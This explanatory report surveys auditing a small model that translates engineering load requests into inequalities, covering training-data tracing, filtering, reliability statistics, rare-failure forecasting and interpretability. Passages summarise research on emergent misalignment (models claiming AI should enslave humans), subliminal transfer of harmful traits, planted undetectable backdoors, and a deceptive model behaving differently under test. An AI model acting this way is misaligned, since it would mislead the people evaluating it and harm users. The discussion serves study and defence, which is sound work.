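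The strongest successor is the Olmo family (formerly written OLMo) from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, adds the training logs. The older OLMo 2 may be more useful for a translator because it includes a 1-billion-parameter model. In autumn 2026, *Answering in the User's Variety* used both generations, up to Olmo 3.1.

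| Models | Parameters | What outsiders can obtain besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Data, reading order, code, checkpoints |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Data, code, checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Data, code, checkpoints, logs |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | Data and training recipes |
| Apertus Mini | Up to 4 billion | The original Apertus data |
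| Comma | 7 billion | Data in the mixture used |

The entry for Apertus 1.5 may be out of date. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, published with the model in July 2026, promised checkpoints within weeks. The developers plan to release new weights at least twice a year, partly to honour requests to delete personal data, and they urge users to update. Each update would change the model that a certifier had examined.

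Checkpoints let the judge find out when a behaviour appeared. The judge could give the rod request to each checkpoint of a translator's base model, find when the model begins to multiply by the safety factor, and look at the training data from just before that point. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints in this way to follow how models acquire language, including Olmo 3 checkpoints from three successive stages of training. But this still leaves a lot of text to search. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and the model was trained on about two billion tokens between one and the next. The data from just before the change may also have mattered only because of something the model had learned much earlier.

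### Data inherited from a larger model

Builders often use a larger model to write their fine-tuning examples. Suppose a large commercial model writes 20,000 requests for rods and beams, each with its inequality. If it tends to fill in 355-megapascal steel when a request omits the grade, the examples will contain that assumption and the translator will probably learn it. A judge with only the translator's weights might never suspect where the assumption came from. An EU summary should name the larger model. With the examples themselves, the judge could count how many fill in a missing grade. Finding out why the larger model fills it in would also require that model's training data.

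A small model can also be shaped by a larger one without training on any text the larger one generated. In distillation, developers train a small model to match a large model's probabilities for each possible next token. *Apertus 1.5*, an announcement from EPFL, one of the Swiss universities involved, describes Apertus Mini as a set of 16 compact models. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.1 0.5B Instruct* covers one of them, which has half a billion parameters. Its training objective gave 90 percent of the weight to matching the probabilities of an Apertus model with 8 billion parameters, and 10 percent to predicting the actual next token. A search of the small model's training documents would therefore miss most of what shaped it. In this case the judge can search the larger model's training data too, because they are public.

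### Matching an output to the text

If the training data are public, a program can search them for places where a model may have learned particular words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds, for a response of typical length, to search the trillions of tokens an Olmo model was trained on.

The tool depends on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary, and takes roughly 40 comparisons even in a trillion tokens. For each word of the response, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that occurs verbatim in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made of rarer words, and shows the documents that contain them.

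This works best on memorised prose. If the translator tells the user that a safety factor of two means "the rod must be able to carry twice the load", OLMoTrace might find the textbook sentence it came from. But *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the tool merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data.

Formal statements are harder to trace because two that express the same kind of constraint, such as "(2 × 2,000) / *A* ≤ 250" and "*k·P* / *area* ≤ *yield*", can share almost no text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem when it changed the variable names in code. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly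 each ranked the true source.

Even a correct match may not explain the decision that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to make moral judgements and traced its responses to training text. Of the tokens that matched, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent were in its final decision. Decisions are usually short, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a judge who traced the translator's output might find sources for every phrase of the explanation but not for the choice to multiply by two.

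### Estimating the influence of an example

Influence functions address that choice more directly by estimating how an output would change if the developer had left out one training example. An example can be influential without sharing any wording with the output. Barez and colleagues describe a model translating an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential examples were pairs of English and Chinese sentences about celebrities, which showed the model how to translate.

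Let *θ* stand for all the model's weights, *z* for one of *n* training examples, and *L*(*z*, *θ*) for the model's loss on that example, a number that is larger when the model predicts it badly. Let *M* be any measure of the output, such as the probability the model gives to the "2" in the rod's inequality. The estimated change in *M* after removing *z* is:

change in *M* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*M*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

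∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. *H* is the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change.

The formula comes from imagining that the developer changes the importance of *z* by a small amount *ε*. The trained weights minimize the average loss, so its gradient there is zero. To keep the gradient at zero after the change, the weights must move by about −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*. Removing the example corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, and multiplying the resulting movement by ∇*M* gives the removal's effect on the output.

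Suppose a model with a single weight predicts the yield strength of some steel from four measurements of 250, 250, 250 and 290 megapascals. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the weight to the average, 260. The formula predicts that removing the 290 will change the weight by (260 − 290) / 4 = −7.5, to 252.5. Retraining on the other three measurements gives 250. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula treats the removal of a quarter of the data as a slight adjustment.

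Language models break the formula's assumptions more seriously. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and *H* often has no usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace *H* with a matrix that has one. The new estimate describes a trained model that adjusts slightly to one example while staying close to its original weights and predictions, rather than a model retrained from scratch.

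The matrix is also enormous. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries and fill about 8 million terabytes at two bytes each. A common shortcut treats each layer of the model separately and approximates its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer that turns 2,000 numbers into another 2,000, this reduces the number of entries from 16 trillion to 8 million.

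How well the estimates match retraining depends on the model. Koh and Liang (2017), who brought influence functions to modern machine learning, found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a tiny image classifier. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly on neural networks. The modified version agrees well with the gentler adjustment it describes, but that is weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer removed the example and retrained. Retraining also produces a slightly different model each time because of chance factors such as the order of the data.

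"Datamodels" trains many models on random subsets of the data and measures how each example's presence changes the output, which takes a lot of compute. TracIn compares the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the output at several checkpoints and adds up the results. It avoids the giant matrix but misses whatever happened between checkpoints.

Actually retraining a small translator may be a simpler way to test the effect of its fine-tuning data than any of these. A builder could remove every example that mentions a safety factor, fine-tune several times, and see whether the rod's inequality changes. If the translator still multiplies by two, it probably learned to do so from its original training text, which few people could afford to retrain on in full.

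### Leaving things out on purpose

If developers can see the data, they can also remove parts of it before training, as Drexler's knowledge metering requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computation.

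The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt.

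This is encouraging for keeping specialist facts out of a translator that doesn't need them. But a builder could not remove knowledge of people this way, because almost every document contains some of it. Filtering by subject also wouldn't remove a tendency to give flattering explanations, which could come from customer reviews, letters and novels.

### What a model learns from harmless data

Even someone who has read every training example may not know what the model learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named owls more than 60 percent of the time when asked for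 its favourite animal, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly, collected its lists of numbers, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

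The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, so the lists apparently contained slight statistical traces that only a near-copy of the teacher would pick up. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the subject of those outputs. They saw the effect in a small network for reading handwritten digits, too. The student recognised more than half the digits correctly, although it had trained on no images of digits and had learned to copy only outputs that did not stand for digits.

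Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect in open models, including one with 7 billion parameters. It depended on a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. A builder who wants a larger model to write fine-tuning examples for a translator can reduce the risk by choosing one from a family unrelated to the translator's. But the builder would need to know the ancestry of both models, which many developers don't disclose.

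In other cases the data are visibly faulty, but the model learns something much broader than the fault. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this result "emergent misalignment".

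In a comparison set, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Models trained on those examples did not become broadly hostile. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found the two sets equally bad, because the difference was in what the surrounding conversation implied about the assistant.

Small models show the same effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it in three families of models, including a model with only half a billion parameters, using examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Nobody has shown that faulty inequalities would do the same to a translator. But a builder who finds that many fine-tuning examples silently omit the safety factor should check the translator's other behavior as well as its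 arithmetic, including whether its explanations have become less honest.

People can also tamper with training data deliberately, and a searcher who doesn't know what to look for may miss it. Signs inside the model may help detect some unintended changes. Barez and colleagues cite research that linked emergent misalignment to particular features, or patterns of internal activity, which sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did.

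## Testing how the model behaves, and what tests can bound

A certifier who has searched the training text may suspect that the translator will misread kiloponds. The certifier can test this directly by sending it requests in kiloponds and checking the formal statements it writes. Such tests require no access to the weights or training data, so a certifier can run them on any translator. A large enough random sample of requests also supports a numerical claim about how often the translator fails.

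### From a sample to a bound

The tester first defines the class of requests the claim will cover. "Requests in English from this workshop's staff for a rod or beam under a steady load" is a usable definition, because anyone can tell whether a request fits it. The tester then draws requests at random from that class, ideally from a log of requests people actually sent, since invented ones tend to be tidier.

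Before seeing any outputs, the tester decides what counts as a faithful translation. An engineer can write a reference statement for each request and check that the translation contains the same conditions. Comparing the text of the two statements doesn't work, because "(2 × 2,000) / *A* ≤ 250" and "*A* ≥ 16" allow the same rods. Comparing the solver's answers is easy to automate but misses some errors. If the user also required the rod to pass through a 10-millimetre hole, the translator could drop that condition and the solver would still return 16 square millimetres. The tester also needs a rule for incomplete requests, for example that a translation passes only if the translator asks for the missing grade of steel or lists the grade it assumed.

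The tester then runs the requests and records every failure and its type. If the developers repair the translator during the test, the tester has to restart the count, because the earlier results came from a different model.

Suppose the translator fails on an unknown fraction *p* of the requests in the class. The chance that it handles one random request correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it handles *n* independent requests correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

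(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A workshop that sends 10,000 requests could still receive ten bad translations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000,000 would take about 3,000,000 clean tests.

The bound applies only to the class of requests that the tester sampled. If 1,000 of the 3,000 requests mentioned a safety factor and the translator never dropped it, the bound on how often it drops one is 3 in 1,000 such requests. Failures raise the bound, to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two. Even a good translator that fails on only 1 request in 10,000 has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

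### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers who build aircraft controls have dealt with this arithmetic for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, which would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

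Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that people can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. A translator for a workshop is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, since it may receive forty requests a day and a computer can run thousands of tests an hour. But they also pointed out that someone must check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. If an engineer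 needs two minutes per translation, checking 3,000 tests takes 100 hours and checking three million takes 100,000 hours, about fifty years of full-time work.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a person should believe after watching a system run without failure. Someone who starts with no strong opinion should give it roughly an even chance of running that long again without failure, so after 3,000 correct translations, the chance that the next 3,000 will all be correct is about even. Anyone who expects a far lower failure rate needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as a careful development process could provide enough confidence. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

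Modest levels of reliability can still be worth measuring. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The rod translator looks like a suitable case if its users can accept a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which they probably can't when the rod is over a pavement.

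### How the assumptions fail

The rule of three applies only if the test requests are independent random draws from the requests that people will send. Those requests can change after testing. Suppose the workshop takes on repair work, so that one request in 50 now comes from an old drawing, and the translator fails on a fifth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 4 in 1,000, four times the bound, although the translator hasn't changed. People may also write more carelessly once they trust a tool. Testing a few hundred recent requests each month would reveal only a large shift.

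The engineer who judges the translations may also be wrong. If the engineer overlooks half of all bad translations, 3,000 passes bound only the rate of errors the engineer would notice, and the bound on all errors is 2 in 1,000. The tester can measure the share overlooked by mixing deliberately faulty translations into the sample and counting how many the engineer catches. The engineer may also reject good translations. If that happens once in every 1,000 good translations, a run of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure even when every translation is good.

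Using another language model as the judge would make three million verdicts affordable, but that model might misread kiloponds in the same way as the translator. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) investigated why even leading models have trouble judging mathematical reasoning written by real students, partly by measuring how well a language model could predict each student's next step. People who ask for rods also write unpredictably, so a tester should measure a model judge's errors on real requests before relying on it.

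A random sample may miss rare inputs. If one request in 100,000 uses kiloponds, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3 percent chance of containing one. To learn how the translator handles kiloponds, the tester has to think of the unit and write requests that use it. If the translator handles all of 300 such requests correctly, its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1 percent.

Finally, the tests may not be independent. A tester who makes 3,000 requests by putting different numbers into 30 sentences has sampled only 30 ways of asking, so the tester may learn very little about how the model responds to other wordings.

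### Rewording and repeating a request

A rewording test changes the wording of a request but not its meaning. The tester might replace "2,000 newtons" with "2 kilonewtons", or "with a safety factor of two" with "it has to be able to take double that". The solver should return 16 square millimetres every time, so a program can flag most inconsistencies without a reference statement. The tester should also make small changes that do alter the meaning, because a translator that ignored the safety factor would produce consistent results however that factor was worded. If the safety factor becomes three, the answer should become 24 square millimetres.

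*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which small changes to a prompt led to very different results. It also notes that success on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject, so a translator that handles a complicated roof truss may fail on a plain rod. A translator can also pass the rewording test and be unfaithful, because it can make the same mistake with every wording.

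A repeatability test sends the same request many times. Outputs often differ because the software chooses each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. Developers can have it always take the most probable token instead, but the output may still vary because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

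A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling. This can change the results slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change can decide which one the software picks, and that token influences everything the model writes afterwards. The rod's inequality might come out correctly when the server is quiet and incorrectly when it is busy. Some software keeps the order of addition fixed, but this usually makes it slower. If the software doesn't do this, the tester should use the same hardware and software as the people who will rely on the translator, and repeat requests under both light and heavy load.

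Running a model several times and taking the majority answer is a common way to reduce random errors. It doesn't help with errors that the model makes consistently, which may account for most of those that remain. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers, and gave them to three fairly small models. The failures clustered on particular values. One problem gave the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, and 86 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio's water term was 1. The model then tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In another problem, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The clustering became stronger as Kim and colleagues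 took the majority over more runs, because voting removed the random errors and left the consistent ones.

The clusters also make rare failures cheaper to measure. Kim and colleagues started with random inputs, found the values that went with failures, and sampled those values more heavily in the next round. They then corrected for the uneven sampling by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the input in real use / probability of the input in the test

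Suppose 1 in 100,000 real requests uses kiloponds, but 500 of 1,000 test requests do. The translator fails on all 500 and on nothing else. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also revealed differences that ordinary scores don't show. On one problem, two models with more than 99.9 percent accuracy had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent. But Kim and colleagues reported results only where they had found enough failures for the method to use, and it can't discover a unit or phrase that the tester left out of the possible inputs.

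### Predicting which requests will fail

If people could tell in advance which requests the translator will get wrong, they could send those to an engineer, and averages would matter less. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night, while the other performs better overall but fails unpredictably. The first is safer because a human driver can take over after dark.

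To measure this kind of predictability, they trained simple programs, called assessors, to predict from the text of a question whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They tested 492 model-assessor pairs on a large set of exam-style questions. They scored each assessor mainly by the chance that it would rate a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Most assessors scored close to 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7.

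They also asked how many questions a user could safely leave to the model. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the assessor rejects questions until the model's error rate on the rest is low enough. Some pairs of model and assessor kept a large share of the questions when the user tolerated 20 percent errors. The share dropped sharply at 10 percent and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5 percent. The assessors' predictions were even worse on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on. These assessors could not come close to supporting an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

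However, they had only the text of the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used the model's activations after it had read a question but before it had written anything. Simple linear formulas applied to those activations could predict whether the model would succeed on mathematics and programming problems. The difficulty encoded in the activations differed systematically from people's judgments of difficulty, so an engineer's opinion about which requests are hard may be a poor guide to where a translator will fail. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) reports that internal signals can also reveal failures partway through an answer.

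A high score for recognising failures doesn't guarantee a warning in time to act. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a simple rule based on the length limit scored 0.999 on Apertus for separating failed responses from good ones, but zero for early warning. The best detector based on activations scored about 0.80 for early warning, with false alarms about 9 percent of the time. Late warnings matter less for a translator than for a chatbot, because an operator can hold back a finished statement before it reaches the solver. But if the translator fails once in several thousand requests, a 9 percent false-alarm rate would send an engineer hundreds of good translations for every bad one.

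### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from near misses in a test that contains no failures. For example, a translator that wrote the rod's inequality correctly might still have had a 1 percent chance of omitting the safety factor. A tester can estimate that chance from the model's token probabilities or by running the request many times.

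Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that one test request in 100 has at least a 0.1 percent chance of losing its safety factor, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. The values of −ln *Q* are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds, and the next two values should be about 3.1 and 2.0:

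| Share of requests | Chance of losing the safety factor is at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest-risk requests in the test. They tried the method mainly on versions of Anthropic's Claude, with requests designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72 percent, and 34 percent of all forecasts were too low.

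A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and did not study what happens when the way people use the model changes.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness. They measured how likely models were to begin a reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low for a model with 600 million parameters.

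One cause is that the test lacks a rare kind of input. If all 1,000 test requests are in newtons, the line describes the translator's near misses with newtons. The translator's behaviour with kiloponds may be unrelated, in which case no method that uses only requests in newtons can forecast it.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly used a small sample of inputs to forecast the highest risks in a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allowed only adjustments that lowered the risk scores, so that the model would not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the typical improvement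 was about threefold. A builder could try the same with a translator, but would still need to train it on examples of the rare kinds of request.

Other researchers estimate the chance of a rare output by making it more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that samples from deliberately unsafe copies of a model and corrects for the difference between the copies and the original. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports a similar reduction for a model with 4 billion parameters. A commenter objected that the altered copy may fail differently from the original. For the rod, the tester might fine-tune a copy of the translator to mishandle safety factors. If the copy omits the safety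 factor while the original occasionally divides by it, the estimate could miss the original's error almost entirely.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the altered copy. They pause at intervals and spend more of the budget on the partly written outputs whose internal activity suggests that a failure is coming. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score all such estimates that can penalise errors in one direction more heavily. That suits the rod example, because an underestimate may lead somebody to trust a rod that breaks, which is worse than the engineer's time wasted by an overestimate. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses possible future methods that would estimate the failure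 rate without finding any input that causes a failure, perhaps by analysing the weights.

Everything a tester infers from outputs also depends on the translator behaving the same in tests as in use. Hubinger pointed out in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that a cautious deceptive model could treat every request as a test until it saw strong evidence to the contrary. A small translator is unlikely to do this by itself, but somebody might have tampered with its training. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a person who controls a model's training can plant some behaviours that no practical amount of testing would find.

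## Explaining how the model works inside

A failure that no test has triggered still has a cause somewhere in the model's weights. So investigators also study what happens inside a model while it runs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. For the rod translator, they would want to know which parts of the model turn "a safety factor of two" into the 2 in the inequality, and on which requests those parts fail.

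Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, then a block of simple units called neurons transforms each token's list separately. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still study it because it is easy to run. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per token.

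### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

The obvious first step is to study individual neurons. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected an older type of network by hand found neurons that tracked brackets, quotation marks and negation. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons is a poor guide to what the model represents.

The leading explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more features than it has neurons, so training gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and must represent three features. It could use directions spread evenly around a circle:

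safety factor = (1, 0)

unit of force = (−0.5, 0.87)

rust = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning. We can still recover each feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If only the safety factor is present, this gives 1 for the safety factor and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative results to zero then leaves only the safety factor.

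If a safety factor and a unit of force occur together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and both features measure only 0.5. Superposition works because most features are absent from most text, so such collisions are rare. Hundreds of neurons also have room for many directions that barely overlap.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that investigators train to undo superposition. Let *x* be the model's activations at one token. The autoencoder computes a list *f* of feature strengths, usually much longer than *x*, and rebuilds *x* from it:

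*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ᵈ*f* + *b*ᵈ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training chooses the matrices *W* and the constants *b*. Each column of *W*ᵈ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. The loss is:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the activations and their reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few describe each token, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

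Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known example, which Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. They needed this test because a feature can be active when a subject comes up without affecting what the model writes.

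An investigator could examine a candidate "safety factor" feature in the same way. The feature should activate on "able to take double that" but not on "two rods", and weakening it should remove the 2 from the inequality.

The loss function can also stop a general feature from activating where it should. Suppose the word "kilonewton" activates a general feature for units of force and a specific one for kilonewtons, each with a strength of 1, and their directions are perpendicular. Together they add 2*λ* to the loss. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can represent the same information with a strength of √2, which adds only 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general one stops activating on kilonewtons, which researchers call absorption. A certifier who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the translator doesn't treat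 kilonewtons as a force.

In a related problem called splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so which features appear depends partly on the size the investigator picked. Barez and colleagues also list dead features, duplicates, and features that change when investigators retrain the autoencoder from another random start.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple detectors using the activations directly were better at spotting harmful requests than detectors built on autoencoder features, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders. Defenders of autoencoders replied that simple detectors need labelled examples of a concept people already have in mind, whereas autoencoders can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Both points seem right. A certifier who already worries about safety factors should probably train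 a simple detector for them and use an autoencoder to look for unexpected concepts.

### Testing a cause by swapping activity

Activation patching tests whether activity at some place in the model causes an output. The investigator prepares two requests that differ in one word, such as the rod request with a safety factor of two and with a safety factor of three. They run the model on the second request and record its activations, then run it on the first and replace the activations at one place with the recorded ones. If the model now writes 3, that place carries the number.

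A patch often produces only part of the full effect. Let *D* be the model's score for "3" minus its score for "2" at the point where it writes the number. If *D* is −4 on the first request, 4 on the second and 2 in the patched run, the patch has moved *D* by 6 of the 8 points between the two requests, or 75 percent. The percentages for different places need not add up to 100, because one place may influence another.

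Investigators also use ablation, which means removing a part of the model to see whether the output stays the same. They replace the part's activations with their average over many inputs (mean ablation) or with its activations on a different input (resample ablation). The choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The most closely studied explanation of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

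An attention head chooses where to read by comparing a query, which it computes at the current token, with a key at each earlier token. It then copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They found the heads that directly affected the choice between the two names, then patched individual connections to find which earlier heads those depended on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads:

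| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Detect that the name has occurred already |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Detect the repeat from the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
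| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Copy the name when investigators disable the name movers |

In effect, the circuit rules out the name that occurs twice and copies the other. The negative name movers are odd because, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes them, they read the same names as the name movers but push the output in the opposite direction.

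The backup heads made removal experiments hard to interpret. When investigators disabled the name movers, the model still mostly produced the right name, as if other heads had taken over. A simpler possibility is that one head lowers a name's score in proportion to how much other heads raise it. Disabling those other heads would then make it lower the score less, so the score would partly recover even though nothing had replaced them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines this kind of explanation by swapping the activity of two name movers at strengths from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap, with 300 pairs of prompts at each strength. Under either explanation, an investigator who disables one part and sees little change can't conclude that the part was doing nothing.

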